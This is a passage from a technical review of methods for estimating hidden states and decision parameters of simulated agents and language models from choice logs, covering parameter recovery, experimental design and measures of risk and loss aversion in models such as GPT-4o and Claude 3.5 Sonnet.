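An eye-tracker could have supplied the missing glances, but no instrument records which of several strategies an agent is following. Consider an agent that chooses 200 times between two options, each of which sometimes pays a reward. It keeps a value Q for each option and updates the one it has just chosen by a standard rule of reinforcement learning:

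new Q = old Q + α · (reward − old Q)

The learning rate α sets how much the latest reward counts in the agent's estimates of the options' values. While the agent is engaged, it chooses between the options by softmax on these values. It sometimes lapses into choosing at random and later becomes engaged again. The log contains the choices and rewards but not the lapses.

### Merging the hidden paths

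Write zₜ for the agent's hidden state at choice t, either engaged or random. The likelihood is a sum over every possible sequence of states:

P(a₁, …, a₂₀₀ | θ) = Σ_z Π_t P(zₜ | zₜ₋₁, θ) · P(aₜ | zₜ, Qₜ, θ)

Two states over 200 choices give 2²⁰⁰ sequences, or about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰. A computer can still get the exact answer almost instantly. The agent is a hidden Markov model, meaning that its next hidden state depends only on the current one, and the forward algorithm for such models merges paths as it goes. For each state k it stores one number, Fₜ(k), the total probability of all paths that end in k and produce the logged choices up to t:

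Fₜ(k) = P(aₜ | k, Qₜ) · Σ_j Fₜ₋₁(j) · P(k | j)

Suppose the agent is equally likely to start in the engaged or the random state and stays in its current state 90% of the time. It picks the higher-valued option 80% of the time when engaged and 50% of the time when random. The log begins with the higher-valued option and then the lower-valued one. After the first choice, the totals are 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 for engaged and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for random. After the second, they are (0.40 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1) × 0.2 = 0.077 and (0.40 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9) × 0.5 = 0.1325. Their sum, 0.2095, is the likelihood of the two choices, and adding up the four paths gives the same number. Each further choice adds only four transitions, so 200 choices need about 800.

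*Identifying the factors governing internal state switches during nonstationary sensory decision-making* computes the likelihood in this way for mice that switch among four strategies. Continuous hidden states can be just as manageable. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) treats a language model's belief about each case as a single unlogged number and averages over it by numerical integration.

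Merging works for the lapsing agent because Qₜ is the same on every path. The values depend only on logged choices and rewards, and the agent learns from them whether or not it is engaged. When the hidden state affects what the agent learns, Qₜ can differ between paths, and this reason for merging no longer holds.

In *Artificial neural networks for model identification and parameter estimation*, Rmus, Pan and colleagues (2024) studied an agent whose internal states are not logged. On each trial it sees a red, a blue and a green arrow, each pointing left or right. The arrow of one colour points to the correct side, and which colour this is changes without warning. The agent learns a value for each colour, picks a colour by softmax and chooses the side that arrow points to. The log records which side the agent chose but not which colour it followed.

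Suppose all three values start at 0.5, the learning rate is 0.4 and the choice precision is 5. Red and blue point left, and the agent goes left and receives a reward of 1. If it was following red, red is now worth 0.7 and blue is still worth 0.5. If it was following blue, blue is worth 0.7 and red 0.5. On the next trial only red points left. The agent goes left with probability 58% under the first history and 21% under the second, so a program has to keep both histories, each with its own set of values. Every trial on which two arrows point to the chosen side doubles the number of histories. After 200 such trials there are again 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ histories, but this time there is no exact way to merge them.

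### Networks that estimate what the log omits

The arrow learner is easy to simulate, so Rmus and colleagues trained a recurrent network on simulated agents with known parameters. A recurrent network reads a log one trial at a time and keeps a memory of earlier trials. Their network returned a single best estimate of each parameter, whereas neural posterior estimation would return a distribution. They compared the network with rejection ABC on the arrow learner and on a second agent whose lapses of attention also affected its learning.

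| Agent | Parameter | Correlation with truth, ABC | Correlation with truth, network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrow learner | Choice precision | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Arrow learner | Learning rate | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Inattentive learner | Choice precision | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Inattentive learner | Learning rate | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Inattentive learner | Persistence of lapses | 0.50 | 0.81 |

A learner's parameters can thus be recovered quite well even when its hidden path cannot. ABC came close on the arrow learner, but only after an extensive search for good summary statistics.

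Some parameters were hard to recover even without a hidden path. For a four-parameter learner with an explicit likelihood, estimates of the learning rate after rewards correlated with the true values at only 0.53 using a likelihood-based method and 0.52 using the network. The two sets of estimates also agreed closely with each other, so Rmus and colleagues conclude that the data and the model limited recovery.

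Some researchers want the hidden states themselves, for instance to compare them with brain activity trial by trial. Pan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Variable Sequence Identification for Cognitive Models with Neural Network Estimators*, trained a similar network, LaseNet, to estimate them. For each type of agent, they simulated up to 9,000 agents making 720 choices each and kept the hidden variables the simulator generated. The network received only what a real log would contain and estimated the hidden variables at every trial. Its training loss was squared error for continuous variables, such as learned values, and log loss for discrete ones, such as the arrow the agent was following. Training took at most half an hour on one graphics processor.

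The five test models were an ordinary learner with four parameters, a nine-parameter learner with random lapses, the arrow learner, a learner with imprecise beliefs about which of 24 rules applied, and a model of mice that switch among three strategies. In the table, errors in value are root-mean-square errors, and percentages are the share of trials whose hidden state was identified correctly.

| Agent | Hidden variable | LaseNet | Comparison method |
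|---|---|---|---|
| Four-parameter learner | Value of chosen option | 0.041 | 0.042 (maximum likelihood) |
| Learner with random lapses | Value of chosen option | 0.141 | 0.164 (maximum likelihood) |
| Strategy-switching mouse | Current strategy | 84.3% | 83.2% (expectation–maximisation) |
| Arrow learner | Value of chosen arrow | 0.122 | 0.405 (particle filter) |
| Arrow learner | Arrow followed | 92.3% | 71.5% (particle filter) |
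| Learner with imprecise beliefs | Rule in force | 54.7% | 45% (nested particle filters) |

The first three rows are the more reliable comparison because those models have computable likelihoods. Pan and colleagues call the mouse model intractable, but its hidden strategy affects only the choices, so the forward algorithm can compute the likelihood. LaseNet roughly matched the likelihood-based estimates in these three rows. It did slightly better on the lapsing learner, probably because maximum likelihood has to estimate all nine parameters first and recovered several of them poorly.

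The large margins in the last three rows are harder to interpret. A particle filter runs many simulated histories and gives more weight to those that agree with the log. Pan and colleagues even gave the filter the true parameters, but its estimate for each trial used only the log up to that trial, whereas LaseNet read the whole log in both directions. If the agent follows red for the next ten trials, it was probably already following red on the current trial, and only LaseNet could use that evidence.

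LaseNet also does not estimate decision parameters such as the learning rate, so an analyst who wants those needs another method. On logs from 85 real mice, LaseNet's estimates largely agreed with the likelihood-based ones, but the mice's true internal states are unknown.

### Learning the agent's best action

A neural network can also replace the slow part of the agent's own calculation. *Inverse Decision-Making Using Neural Amortized Bayesian Actors* (Straub, Niehues et al., 2024) applies this to tasks such as throwing a bean bag at a target. In the model, the thrower sees the distance imprecisely, combines what she sees with her expectation of where targets usually are, and aims where her expected loss is lowest. The bag then lands with some random error. For most loss functions no formula gives the best aim, so without the network a Markov chain would have to find it numerically for every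 throw at every step.

Straub and colleagues trained a network to supply the aim for any parameters:

1. Draw the thrower's parameters θ and a noisy impression m of the distance.
2. Let the network propose an aim.
3. Simulate distances consistent with m and landing points for that aim, and average the thrower's cost over them.
4. Adjust the network to reduce this cost, and repeat.

The network is trained to minimise the thrower's own loss, so nobody has to solve the problem beforehand. Once the network can supply the best aim, the landing point given m and θ follows a log-normal distribution. The impression m stays hidden, but it does not carry over from one throw to the next, so the analyst can sample it along with the parameters. She again has a usable likelihood, so she can change the prior or add throws without retraining. Training took ten minutes, and drawing 20,000 posterior samples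 for 60 trials took ten seconds.

Squared-error cost does have a formula for the best aim. On 100 simulated datasets, Straub and colleagues recovered the parameters as accurately with the network as with the formula. A developer could similarly train one policy that takes the reward weight as an input, instead of retraining an AI agent for every weight.

A fast likelihood does not resolve ambiguities in the model. Suppose long throws take effort, and let β be the weight on accuracy, with 1 − β on effort. The best aim is then:

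aim = c · β · μ^w · m^(1−w)

Here μ is the distance the thrower expects, w is the weight she gives to that expectation, and c depends only on the noise levels. If her vision is as imprecise as her expectation, w is 0.5. Someone with β = 0.9 and μ = 1.5 then aims the same way at every distance as someone with β = 0.8 and μ = 1.9, so an analyst cannot tell whether the second person throws short to save effort or because she expects near targets.

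An analyst can tell the two people apart by making the target easier to see. Halving the visual noise lowers w to 0.2 and makes the second person's throws about 7% shorter than the first's. Straub and colleagues simulated this with 45 trials at each of two noise levels, and the posteriors for β and μ were narrower and less correlated than with 90 trials at either level alone. In real data from a task in which people reproduced a force, the inferred expectation varied greatly with the cost function the analyst assumed.

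### Which task reveals a planning horizon?

Straub and colleagues used intuition to choose how to vary the task. In *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design*, Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues (2026) instead calculated which version of a task would be most informative about an agent's planning horizon and working memory.

The simulated planner performs Mouselab, a task psychologists use to follow people's planning click by click. It sees a tree whose nodes hide rewards of −4, −2, 2 or 4. Each node it reveals reduces its total reward by 1. When it stops clicking, it takes one path from the root to a tip and collects the rewards along it. The planner has two unknown parameters. Its horizon, from 1 to 3, is the number of further actions it considers. Its memory size, 2 or 5, is the number of revealed values it remembers, and it treats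 anything older as unseen. It chooses by softmax with a known precision of 2.

The log does not record the contents of the planner's memory, but the analyst can work them out from the order of the clicks by assuming a memory size. Each memory size gives only one sequence of hidden states, so the likelihood is the product of the probabilities of the individual clicks. Dubey and colleagues replayed each log under every combination of parameter values and normalised the results to get the exact posterior.

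To compare tasks they used expected information gain, the average amount by which a log from the task reduces uncertainty about the parameters:

EIG(task) = entropy of prior − average entropy of posterior

Entropy is −Σ p · log p. For three equally likely horizons it is log 3, or 1.10, which is also the most information any behaviour log could add. A task that always ruled out one horizon and left the other two equally likely would score log 3 − log 2, or 0.41. The score is an average over simulated behaviour logs, so an analyst can calculate it before collecting any data.

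#### When looking further ahead changes nothing

The smallest tree in the study appears to have only a root and two tips. Before any click, each tip is worth 0 on average. If the agent reveals one, it can take that tip if its value is 2 or 4 and the other tip if the value is negative, for an average of 1.5. After the cost of the click, the gain is 0.5. A second click is never worth its cost. If the first tip is 2, for example, revealing the other helps only if it is 4, which adds 2 a quarter of the time, while the click costs 1 every time. A planner that looks three actions ahead calculates that it should stop after one click, and a planner that looks one action ahead never considers a second. They assign the same value to every action, so their clicks have the same distribution. Memory makes no difference either, because there are only two values to remember.

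With one more level, each of two middle nodes leads to two tips. A planner with a horizon of 1 values a first click on any of the six nodes at 0.5. With a horizon of 2, a middle node is worth 1.0 and a tip only 0.75, because learning about a middle node makes a well-chosen second click more useful. The planner with a horizon of 1 starts with a middle node 31% of the time, and the one with a horizon of 2 does so 44% of the time. The horizon is now identifiable, although a single first click provides little information about it.

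#### Recovery in each tree

The next table gives the results for trees with two branches at each node, when the memory size is known to be 2 and each log contains five runs of the task. An estimate counts as correct if the most probable horizon is the true one, so random guessing would be correct a third of the time.

| Depth of tree | Expected information gain | Correct, exact posterior | Correct, neural network |
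|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 33% | 40% |
| 3 | 0.26 | 60% | 43% |
| 4 | 0.39 | 65% | 54% |
| 5 | 0.50 | 69% | 55% |
| 6 | 0.52 | 72% | 45% |

With ten runs per log, the exact posterior was correct 83% of the time at depth 6 and still 33% at depth 2. (The network's 40% at depth 2 must be luck.)

When the memory size was also unknown, the exact posterior identified the right one of six combinations of horizon and memory size in 17%, 65%, 80% and 88% of logs at depths 2, 3, 4 and 5. The 88% is oddly higher than the 79% for the horizon alone at depth 5 with ten runs and a known memory size, since knowing the memory size should never make a correct analysis worse. Each figure is based on only 20 or 25 simulated logs per parameter setting, so differences of several percentage points between trees may be noise.

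The network in the last column is the study's amortised version. It takes a description of the tree and the log, and outputs a probability for each parameter value. Dubey and colleagues trained it mainly to reproduce the exact posteriors of simulated logs, and gave it a second output that predicts the information gain directly. The second output ranked the trees almost exactly as the full calculation did. The network's posterior was much worse, and at depth 6 it lost most of the log's information about the horizon. An analyst could use this network to choose a tree, but should then compute the posterior exactly. In the comparison with both parameters unknown, ranking the trees by size gave the same order.

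#### Why no tree was best for every aim

Dubey and colleagues conclude that the best tree depends on the agent and on what the analyst wants. Their evidence is strongest on the difference between total information and information per click. The tree of depth 5 gave the most total information for five of the six parameter combinations, but depth 3 gave the most per click for four combinations and depth 4 for the other two. Larger trees reveal more about the agent partly because the agent clicks more in them, which matters if participants are paid by the hour or model calls are expensive.

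The claim that the most informative tree can differ from the one with the best recovery has weaker support. The smallest tree contains no information about the planner's horizon or memory size, so all six combinations have the same posterior probability. The program almost certainly breaks the tie by taking the first combination on the list, which would make it right every time for that combination and wrong for the other five. This matches the overall score of 17% and the perfect recovery reported for planners with a horizon of 1 and a memory size of 2. The study attributes that perfect recovery to small trees being able to identify simple strategies reliably.

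With ten runs per log, a three-branch tree of depth 4 recovered the horizon in 85% of logs, two or three percentage points more often than the two-branch tree of depth 6, although its information gain was lower (0.66 against 0.74). The two measures can in principle rank trees differently, because information gain also rises when a log makes a wrong horizon less likely without changing which horizon is most probable. The difference in recovery is too small to establish that this happened here.

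All the planners in the study were simulated, each with one of three horizons. A real agent might plan further ahead on some problems than on others, and a different tree could be best for detecting that variation.

### Recovery as parameters are added

*Inferring Hidden Motives* (Stanley, Zhang and Lewis, 2025) shows that parameter recovery can deteriorate quickly even when only the parameters are hidden. In its task, a chooser picks between two ways of paying herself and another player, with random payoffs from 1 to 5. Her utility function can include weights for self-interest, altruism, envy (dislike of being behind) and guilt (dislike of being ahead), and exponents that make her response to larger amounts nonlinear. The choice rule is softmax, so the likelihood is explicit.

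For each number of parameters from one to nine, they took the utility function that best described human choices, simulated 73 choosers playing 60 games each, and fitted the same function to the simulated choices. The table shows the average correlation between true and recovered parameter values.

| Parameters | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.44 |

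The decline is uneven because the functions differ in which parameters they contain as well as how many. The six-parameter function is not the seven-parameter one with a term removed, and it includes an exponent with a correlation of only 0.05. In the seven-parameter function, which Stanley and colleagues chose for their main analysis, the correlations were 0.86 for altruism, 0.83 for self-interest, 0.71 for envy and 0.60 for guilt, but below 0.4 for two of the three exponents.

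Sixty choices between two options provide little evidence for estimating nine parameters. In most of these functions, a change in the overall size of the weights can also be offset by a change in choice precision, as with the gambler's curvature. Stanley and colleagues therefore added a small penalty on large values so that the fitting program would settle on one solution.

Averages over the group were more trustworthy than estimates for individuals. Stanley and colleagues took the values they had fitted to 73 real people, simulated new choices from them and fitted the model again. The average guilt weight was off by only 0.03 of the standard deviation between people, while the averages for the two exponents recovered worst were off by about a third of a standard deviation. Such averages can be enough for a study of human motives, but an analyst with a single AI agent needs reliable individual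 estimates. She can, however, have the agent play far more than 60 games and choose the payoffs that best separate the parameters she cares about.

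## Language models choosing under uncertainty

Several parameters of the payment game were hard to recover even though its likelihood was explicit. Helzner found a similar problem in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, which measures how closely an agent's choices follow subjective expected utility theory. In this theory, a rational agent assigns a probability and a utility to each possible outcome and picks the option with the highest average utility, weighted by those probabilities.

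In one of the tasks, a language model compares several insurance claims and picks one to forward for investigation. Neither, one or both of two investigators may agree that the claim deserves it. The analyst's formula for the choice has three unknown parts. The beliefs ψ are the probabilities the agent gives to the three outcomes for each claim. The analyst describes each claim by a list of numbers and assumes that one set of unknown weights turns these numbers into probabilities for every claim. The utilities v are 0 for the worst outcome and 1 for the best, so only the middle one is unknown. The sensitivity α is a choice precision. The agent chooses by softmax, and the value of claim r is its expected utility:

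η_r = Σ_k ψ_rk · v_k

Without fixed ends for the utility scale, doubling every utility and halving α would leave the choices unchanged.

The likelihood is again a product of choice probabilities. Helzner samples from the posterior with Stan, a standard program for Markov chain Monte Carlo. Because this method uses no simulation-based approximation, any failure to recover a parameter must have another cause.

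### Beliefs and utilities that compensate for each other

Helzner simulated 50 logs with parameters drawn from the prior and fitted each one. The 90% intervals for α contained the true value in 45 of the 50, and the errors averaged close to zero, although the prior pulled down the estimates for the most sensitive agents. The intervals for beliefs and utilities were wide, and the joint posterior over beliefs and utilities was hardly narrower than the prior.

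Suppose an agent values convincing both investigators at 1, exactly one at 0.6, and neither at 0. If it thinks a claim has a 20% chance of convincing both and a 50% chance of convincing exactly one, the claim's expected utility is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5. A second agent that puts the chance of convincing both at 30%, agrees about the 50%, and values convincing exactly one at 0.4 also gets 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5. The choice depends on beliefs and utilities only through expected utility. With many claims, the difference in beliefs would have to offset the difference in utilities for every claim at once, and the weights shared across claims rarely allow an exact match. In a log of realistic size, however, a rough match is enough to hide the difference between the agents.

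Sensitivity, α, could in principle have the same problem, because the log-odds of choosing r over s are α(η_r − η_s), so a higher α can compensate for smaller differences in expected utility. This hardly affected the estimates of α in the simulations, but those used Helzner's prior and choice of tasks, and an analyst with a different design would have to check again.

### Identifiable in principle, weakly informed in practice

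One remedy is to add choices whose probabilities the analyst knows. Suppose the agent chooses between the middle outcome for certain and an even chance of the best or the worst. The log-odds of taking the certain outcome are α(v − 0.5), where v is the middle utility, and do not depend on the agent's beliefs. If the agent instead chooses between the best outcome and the worst, the log-odds of taking the best are α. Together, the two kinds of choice determine both α and v. Helzner proves more generally that if the lotteries are varied enough, these choices alone identify the utilities and the sensitivity.

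To measure the practical benefit, Helzner simulated three logs for each of 100 sets of true parameters. The first had 25 choices with unknown probabilities, the second had 50, and the third had 25 with unknown probabilities and 25 with known ones. The second and third logs are the same length, so comparing them shows the effect of the kind of choice. Compared with the second log, the third narrowed the intervals for utility by 0.8%, but it left the error in utility practically unchanged and gave no detectable improvement in sensitivity. Going from 25 to 50 choices with unknown probabilities cut the error in sensitivity by 27.1% (90% interval 15% to 38.5%), close to the 29% reduction that doubling the number of independent observations usually brings.

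Twenty-five choices with known probabilities reveal little about an agent's utilities if the agent chooses erratically. At α = 1, the median of the prior, an agent with a middle utility of 0.4 takes the certain outcome 47.5% of the time, and one with a utility of 0.6 takes it 52.5% of the time. The sampling error over 25 choices is 10 percentage points, and it would take about 400 choices to reduce it to 2.5 points, half the gap between the two agents. At α = 20, where agents choose much more consistently, the same two agents take the certain outcome 12% and 88% of the time, so a handful of choices would separate them.

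Choices among the 30 options could not determine the language models' belief weights, no matter how many choices were recorded. The weights had 64 or 96 free numbers, and the options gave only 29 independent differences in expected utility. In the simulations, by contrast, the weights had 10 free numbers and the 15 options gave up to 14 independent differences. Helzner checked 20 draws from the prior and found the weights identifiable near every one.

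### Why calibration checks miss this

Helzner also ran simulation-based calibration (SBC) with 999 simulated logs, and the ranks were consistent with a uniform distribution for sensitivity, beliefs and utilities. A parameter can pass this check even when the logs contain little information about it. Deistler and colleagues warned about the extreme case, a method that returns the prior. For example, the prior for the middle utility is uniform between 0 and 1. A broken program that ignores the log would draw its posterior values from this prior. SBC draws the true value from the same prior, so the ranks would be uniform. The program's 90% interval would always run from 0.05 to 0.95, and it would contain the true value 90% of the time.

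Another version of the test can catch the broken program. For each simulated log, the analyst ranks the likelihood at the true values among the likelihoods at the posterior draws. If the log contains any information, the true values will tend to fit it better than random draws from the prior, so the ranks will cluster at the high end.

Helzner's posterior would also pass that test, and should, because it accurately reflects how little information the log contains about beliefs and utilities. Testing combinations of parameters would not change the result, since ranks measure whether the uncertainty is right, not how large it is. The analyst has to judge its size from the width of the intervals or from posterior contraction.

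### Sampling temperature in two older models

Helzner then applied the method to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at five sampling temperatures each. Besides the insurance claims, the models chose among gambles on urns that paid between $0 and $3, some with unclear odds. Each model made about 300 choices per task at each temperature. The logs contained much more information about α than about the beliefs. The standard deviation of log α fell from 0.75 in the prior to between 0.21 and 0.29 in the posterior, a contraction of 0.85 to 0.92.

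| Model and task | Change in α per unit of temperature | 90% interval | Probability that α falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, insurance | −24.6 | −52.4 to −6.7 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4o, urns | −38.4 | −72.1 to −10.0 | 0.98 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, insurance | −2.9 | −42.9 to 30.8 | 0.56 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, urns | −15.0 | −52.2 to 19.6 | 0.77 |

The data support an effect of temperature for GPT-4o in both tasks but are inconclusive for Claude. In the insurance task, Helzner calculates that Claude's slope would have needed a magnitude of about 36 to be detected reliably, so even an effect as large as GPT-4o's would probably have been missed. The probability that GPT-4o's slope in that task is steeper than Claude's is 0.82. Changing the prior on α moved the slopes somewhat but did not change these conclusions.

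The meaning of α is less clear than its interval suggests. If temperature only divided the strength of a fixed preference, raising it from 0.3 to 0.7 would cut α by 57%. For GPT-4o on the urns, the estimate fell by 7%, from 107 to 99.5. The fitted α presumably also reflects systematic behaviour that the formula omits and treats as noise. Each model also wrote an assessment of every claim or urn before choosing, and a separate program turned these texts into the 32 numbers that describe each option. Temperature affected both the assessments and the choices, so the fall in α could come from either. On the urns, an agent that dislikes unclear odds can also look exactly like one that is pessimistic about them.

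Both models date from 2024, and the results may not hold for their successors.

### Fitted risk and loss aversion

Most studies of risk in language models use prospect theory, a psychological account of how people choose between gambles. In a common version, a gain of x is worth x^r, as it was for the gambler, and a loss of x is worth −λ · x^r. The parameter λ measures loss aversion, and at λ = 2 a loss counts twice as much as an equal gain. Many versions also let the agent overweight or underweight small probabilities. A softmax rule with choice precision b turns the values into choices.

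When both options involve only losses, λ multiplies every value, so the choices depend on the product b · λ. In these choices, an agent with λ = 2 and b = 1 behaves exactly like one with λ = 1 and b = 2. An analyst can separate the two parameters only with choices that also involve gains.

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, show how much this can matter. They gave 20 language models and 360 people variants of three pairs of gambles and fitted two versions of the theory to the same choices. The first version used λ and a single precision, and the second dropped λ and used separate precisions for gains and losses. For people choosing between explicitly described gambles, the two versions fitted about equally well, but the estimate of r was 0.04 (extreme risk aversion) with the first and 0.87 (mild risk aversion) with the second. For several reasoning models, the first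 version's estimates of both λ and the precision reached 1,000, the highest value allowed.

Very consistent choices make r hard to estimate, even without losses. Suppose a model always prefers a 70% chance of $100 to a sure $50. If it takes the probabilities at face value, r must be above 0.51, but any higher value fits, and so does any sufficiently high precision. In the second version of the theory, Ge and colleagues estimate r at 0.87 for GPT-5.1 and 1.33 for Olmo-3-32B-Think. Taken literally, these values mean that GPT-5.1 avoids risk and Olmo-3-32B-Think seeks it. But both models chose so consistently, among so few gambles, that the difference may mean little. The fitted formulas still predicted held-out choices almost perfectly for both models. Ge and colleagues advise against treating the values as precise estimates, and their main text reports no recovery test.

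Four other studies estimate loss aversion. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had five models draw cards from decks with unknown payoffs. *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave four generations of OpenAI models 90 choices between a sure amount and a gamble, in 30 sessions each. *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025) and *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) fitted prospect theory to choices between gambles with stated odds.

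| Study | Estimated loss aversion | Evidence given for the estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Higher than people's in four of five models | Convergence of the sampler |
| Wang and colleagues | Falls from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, where it is neutral or lower | Fit to the choices |
| *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* | Above 1 in some models, below 1 in others | Fit, checked for each model first |
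| *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* | About neutral | Bootstrap intervals |

The models and tasks differ, so these results need not contradict one another. But none of the checks in the last column shows that the method would return the right λ if prospect theory were true. Convergence means separate runs of the sampler give similar results. A bootstrap interval shows how much an estimate would vary with a different sample of choices, and it can be narrow around a biased value.

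A recovery test would be a useful check on the trend that Wang and colleagues found. They estimated five parameters from each session's 90 choices. In the payment game, estimating five parameters from 60 choices gave an average correlation of 0.69 between true and recovered values, although that was a different model. Averaging over 30 sessions reduces random error but not bias. Choice precision also rose from one generation to the next, and precision and loss aversion can compensate for each other in the choices between losses. To test whether the trend is an artefact, an analyst could simulate agents with constant loss aversion (λ) and increasing precision, then check whether the estimates of λ stay constant. Wang and colleagues describe no such test in their methods section. They report only that the fitting program started from 50 random points to avoid poor solutions.

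### When the choices are too random

A recovery test can also show which agents a parameter is worth reporting for. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, had people and language models look for the one button in four that usually lights up red. Their formula includes a memory parameter, which sets whether early or late evidence counts more, and a precision for the final answer. They report that the parameters can be recovered from simulated data, except that the data only weakly constrain memory for agents that choose almost at random. The formula multiplies the remembered evidence by the precision before adding it to any fixed preference for a button, so when the precision is near zero, the evidence and the memory parameter have almost no effect on the choice.

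The same thing happens in Helzner's model, where beliefs and utilities have no effect on choices at α = 0. Ge and colleagues' reasoning models are at the other extreme, with precision so high that the data put no upper limit on it. Estimating the parameters jointly works best for agents in between, which make some mistakes but fewer when more is at stake.

### Asking for the belief

*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026) avoids having to infer models' beliefs by asking for them. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, flew a simulated drone, prioritised patients and invested money. In each task, the model first stated how risky the situation was and then chose how cautiously to act. Regressing the action on the stated risk gives a curve whose average height measures the model's willingness to take risks.

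If the risk a model states is the belief behind its action, using that number in the inference removes the trade-off between beliefs and preferences as explanations for the action. A model that acts cautiously because it estimates a higher risk would no longer look risk-averse. But the stated number may differ from whatever drives the choice, or writing it down may influence the choice. Sun and colleagues found that most models gave similar answers when the same situation came up again, but repeated trials can only show that the behaviour is stable, which doesn't establish that the stated risk is accurate.

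They also report that, without Grok 4, the models ranked in the same order from cautious to bold in all three tasks. Grok 4 was the boldest in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two. With all six models included, the ranking in the drone task had a rank correlation of only 0.33 with each of the others, which is indistinguishable from chance. A risk parameter estimated in one task therefore does not reliably predict an unfamiliar model's behaviour in another.

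### Reading preferences from output probabilities

All these studies infer the strength of a preference from recorded choices, but Buchanan and Foster read it directly from the model's output when they can. A language model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If the model has to answer A or B with a single token, the difference between the two logits is the log-odds of the choice at a sampling temperature of 1.

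Their models chose between investments with a stated average return m and standard deviation s, both in percent. Buchanan and Foster assume that an investment has this value:

V = m − ρ · (s² + m²)

Here ρ is risk aversion. The difference between the logits is then:

u_A − u_B = κ · (V_A − V_B) + c

The scale κ is the choice precision at a temperature of 1, and c is any advantage that option A gets from its label or position. Each menu appears twice, with the labels swapped the second time. The swap reverses the sign of the difference in value but leaves c unchanged, so taking half the difference between the two logit gaps removes c. A regression over 680 menus then gives a coefficient of κ for the return and −κρ for the term in brackets. Dividing the second coefficient by the first and changing the sign gives ρ. The menus vary return and risk separately, so the regression can distinguish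 precision from risk aversion.

Reading a model's logits requires far fewer observations than counting its choices. Suppose one investment returns 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and another returns 12% with a standard deviation of 20%. For Qwen3-14B, the fitted values of κ = 0.632 and ρ = 0.003 predict a logit gap of about 3.6, or a 97% chance of choosing the second. Estimating that gap from choices alone, with a standard error of 0.1, would take about 4,000 choices. With the logits, two passes through the model are enough, one for each order of the options.

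Buchanan and Foster did this for seven open-weight models. For five closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, they estimated the same parameters from repeated choices. All twelve models were estimated to be risk-averse, with ρ between 0.003 and 0.011. But when they added a third investment that was worse than both others on return and risk, the odds of choosing one of the original two over the other changed in every model. How much a model values an option should not depend on a third option that is clearly worse, so the logits are an imperfect measure of that value, even though they measure the model's output exactly.

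Buchanan and Foster also ran a recovery test on a real language model. They trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B to choose as if ρ were 0.0001 or 0.0045, then estimated ρ from menus left out of the training. The estimates were 0.000087 and 0.004560, which are off by 13% and 1.3%. They write that both targets lie within the 95% intervals, but the targets are about 4 and 3.5 of their reported standard errors from the estimates. The errors are small in practical terms and could come from imperfect training as well as from the estimator. The test shows that the method can recover ρ from a model that fits the formula the estimator assumes. Because the training taught the copies to follow that formula, the test doesn't show how well it describes a model without this training.

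### When output probabilities are not available

If a model writes a reasoning trace before answering, the logits at the answer give the probability of each option after that particular trace, but the analyst needs the average over all possible traces. Saving the trace does not help, because once it has concluded that B is better, the probability of B is likely to be close to one however risk-averse the model is. Buchanan and Foster therefore limit their claims to choices made without deliberation.

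The method also needs the probability of each action, which many logs do not record. The analyst then has to run the same model on the same inputs again, and cannot recover the probabilities if the developer has withdrawn the model or does not reveal them. The method is harder to apply to agents that act through long commands, because the same action can be written in many ways and the analyst would have to add up the probabilities of all of them.

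An analyst who can still query the model can run it repeatedly with its reasoning left on and count its choices. As with the gambler, menus near the point of indifference are the most useful. Other things being equal, the information in a choice is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the model picks one option, so a choice at 50% provides nearly nine times as much information as one at 97%.

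A reasoning model may give almost the same answer each time a choice is repeated, but the analyst can still change the sure amount until the answer switches. If a model chooses a 70% chance of $100 over a sure $60 but not over a sure $62, and does not distort the probabilities, its r lies between 0.70 and 0.75. This range does not depend on the model's choice precision, which these answers cannot determine.

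## Language-model agents in social dilemmas

The gambles in the last section mostly affected only the chooser. In a social dilemma, each player gains by looking after itself, but the group does better if everyone gives something up. An agent's choice then depends on how much it cares about the other player, what it expects that player to do and how far ahead it looks. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) estimates an agent's preferences together with the way it plans and chooses, using a formula called the Preference-Behavior Model.

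### What the agent values and how it chooses

Each game ends with total earnings X for the agent, total earnings Y for its partner and an environmental result E. The agent's utility is:

U = (1/10) · {θ_m · [(1 − θ_a) · X + θ_a · Y] − θ_eq · |X − Y| + θ_env · E}

θ_m is the importance of money to the agent, and the altruism θ_a is the share of that weight placed on the partner's earnings. The agent dislikes a gap between the two players' earnings if θ_eq is positive and likes one if it is negative. θ_env is the importance of the environment. Dividing by 10, the number of tokens players receive per round, only sets the unit.

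Five behavioural parameters turn these values into choices:

- The choice precision β works as in the softmax rule.
- The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, shrinks the value of later rounds.
- The one-step weight ω is the probability that the agent considers only the current round.
- The repetition bias b makes the agent more likely to repeat its last action, or less likely if b is negative.
- The lapse rate ε is the probability that it picks an action at random.

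The agent can choose any whole number from 0 to 10, so there are eleven actions. The probability of action a is:

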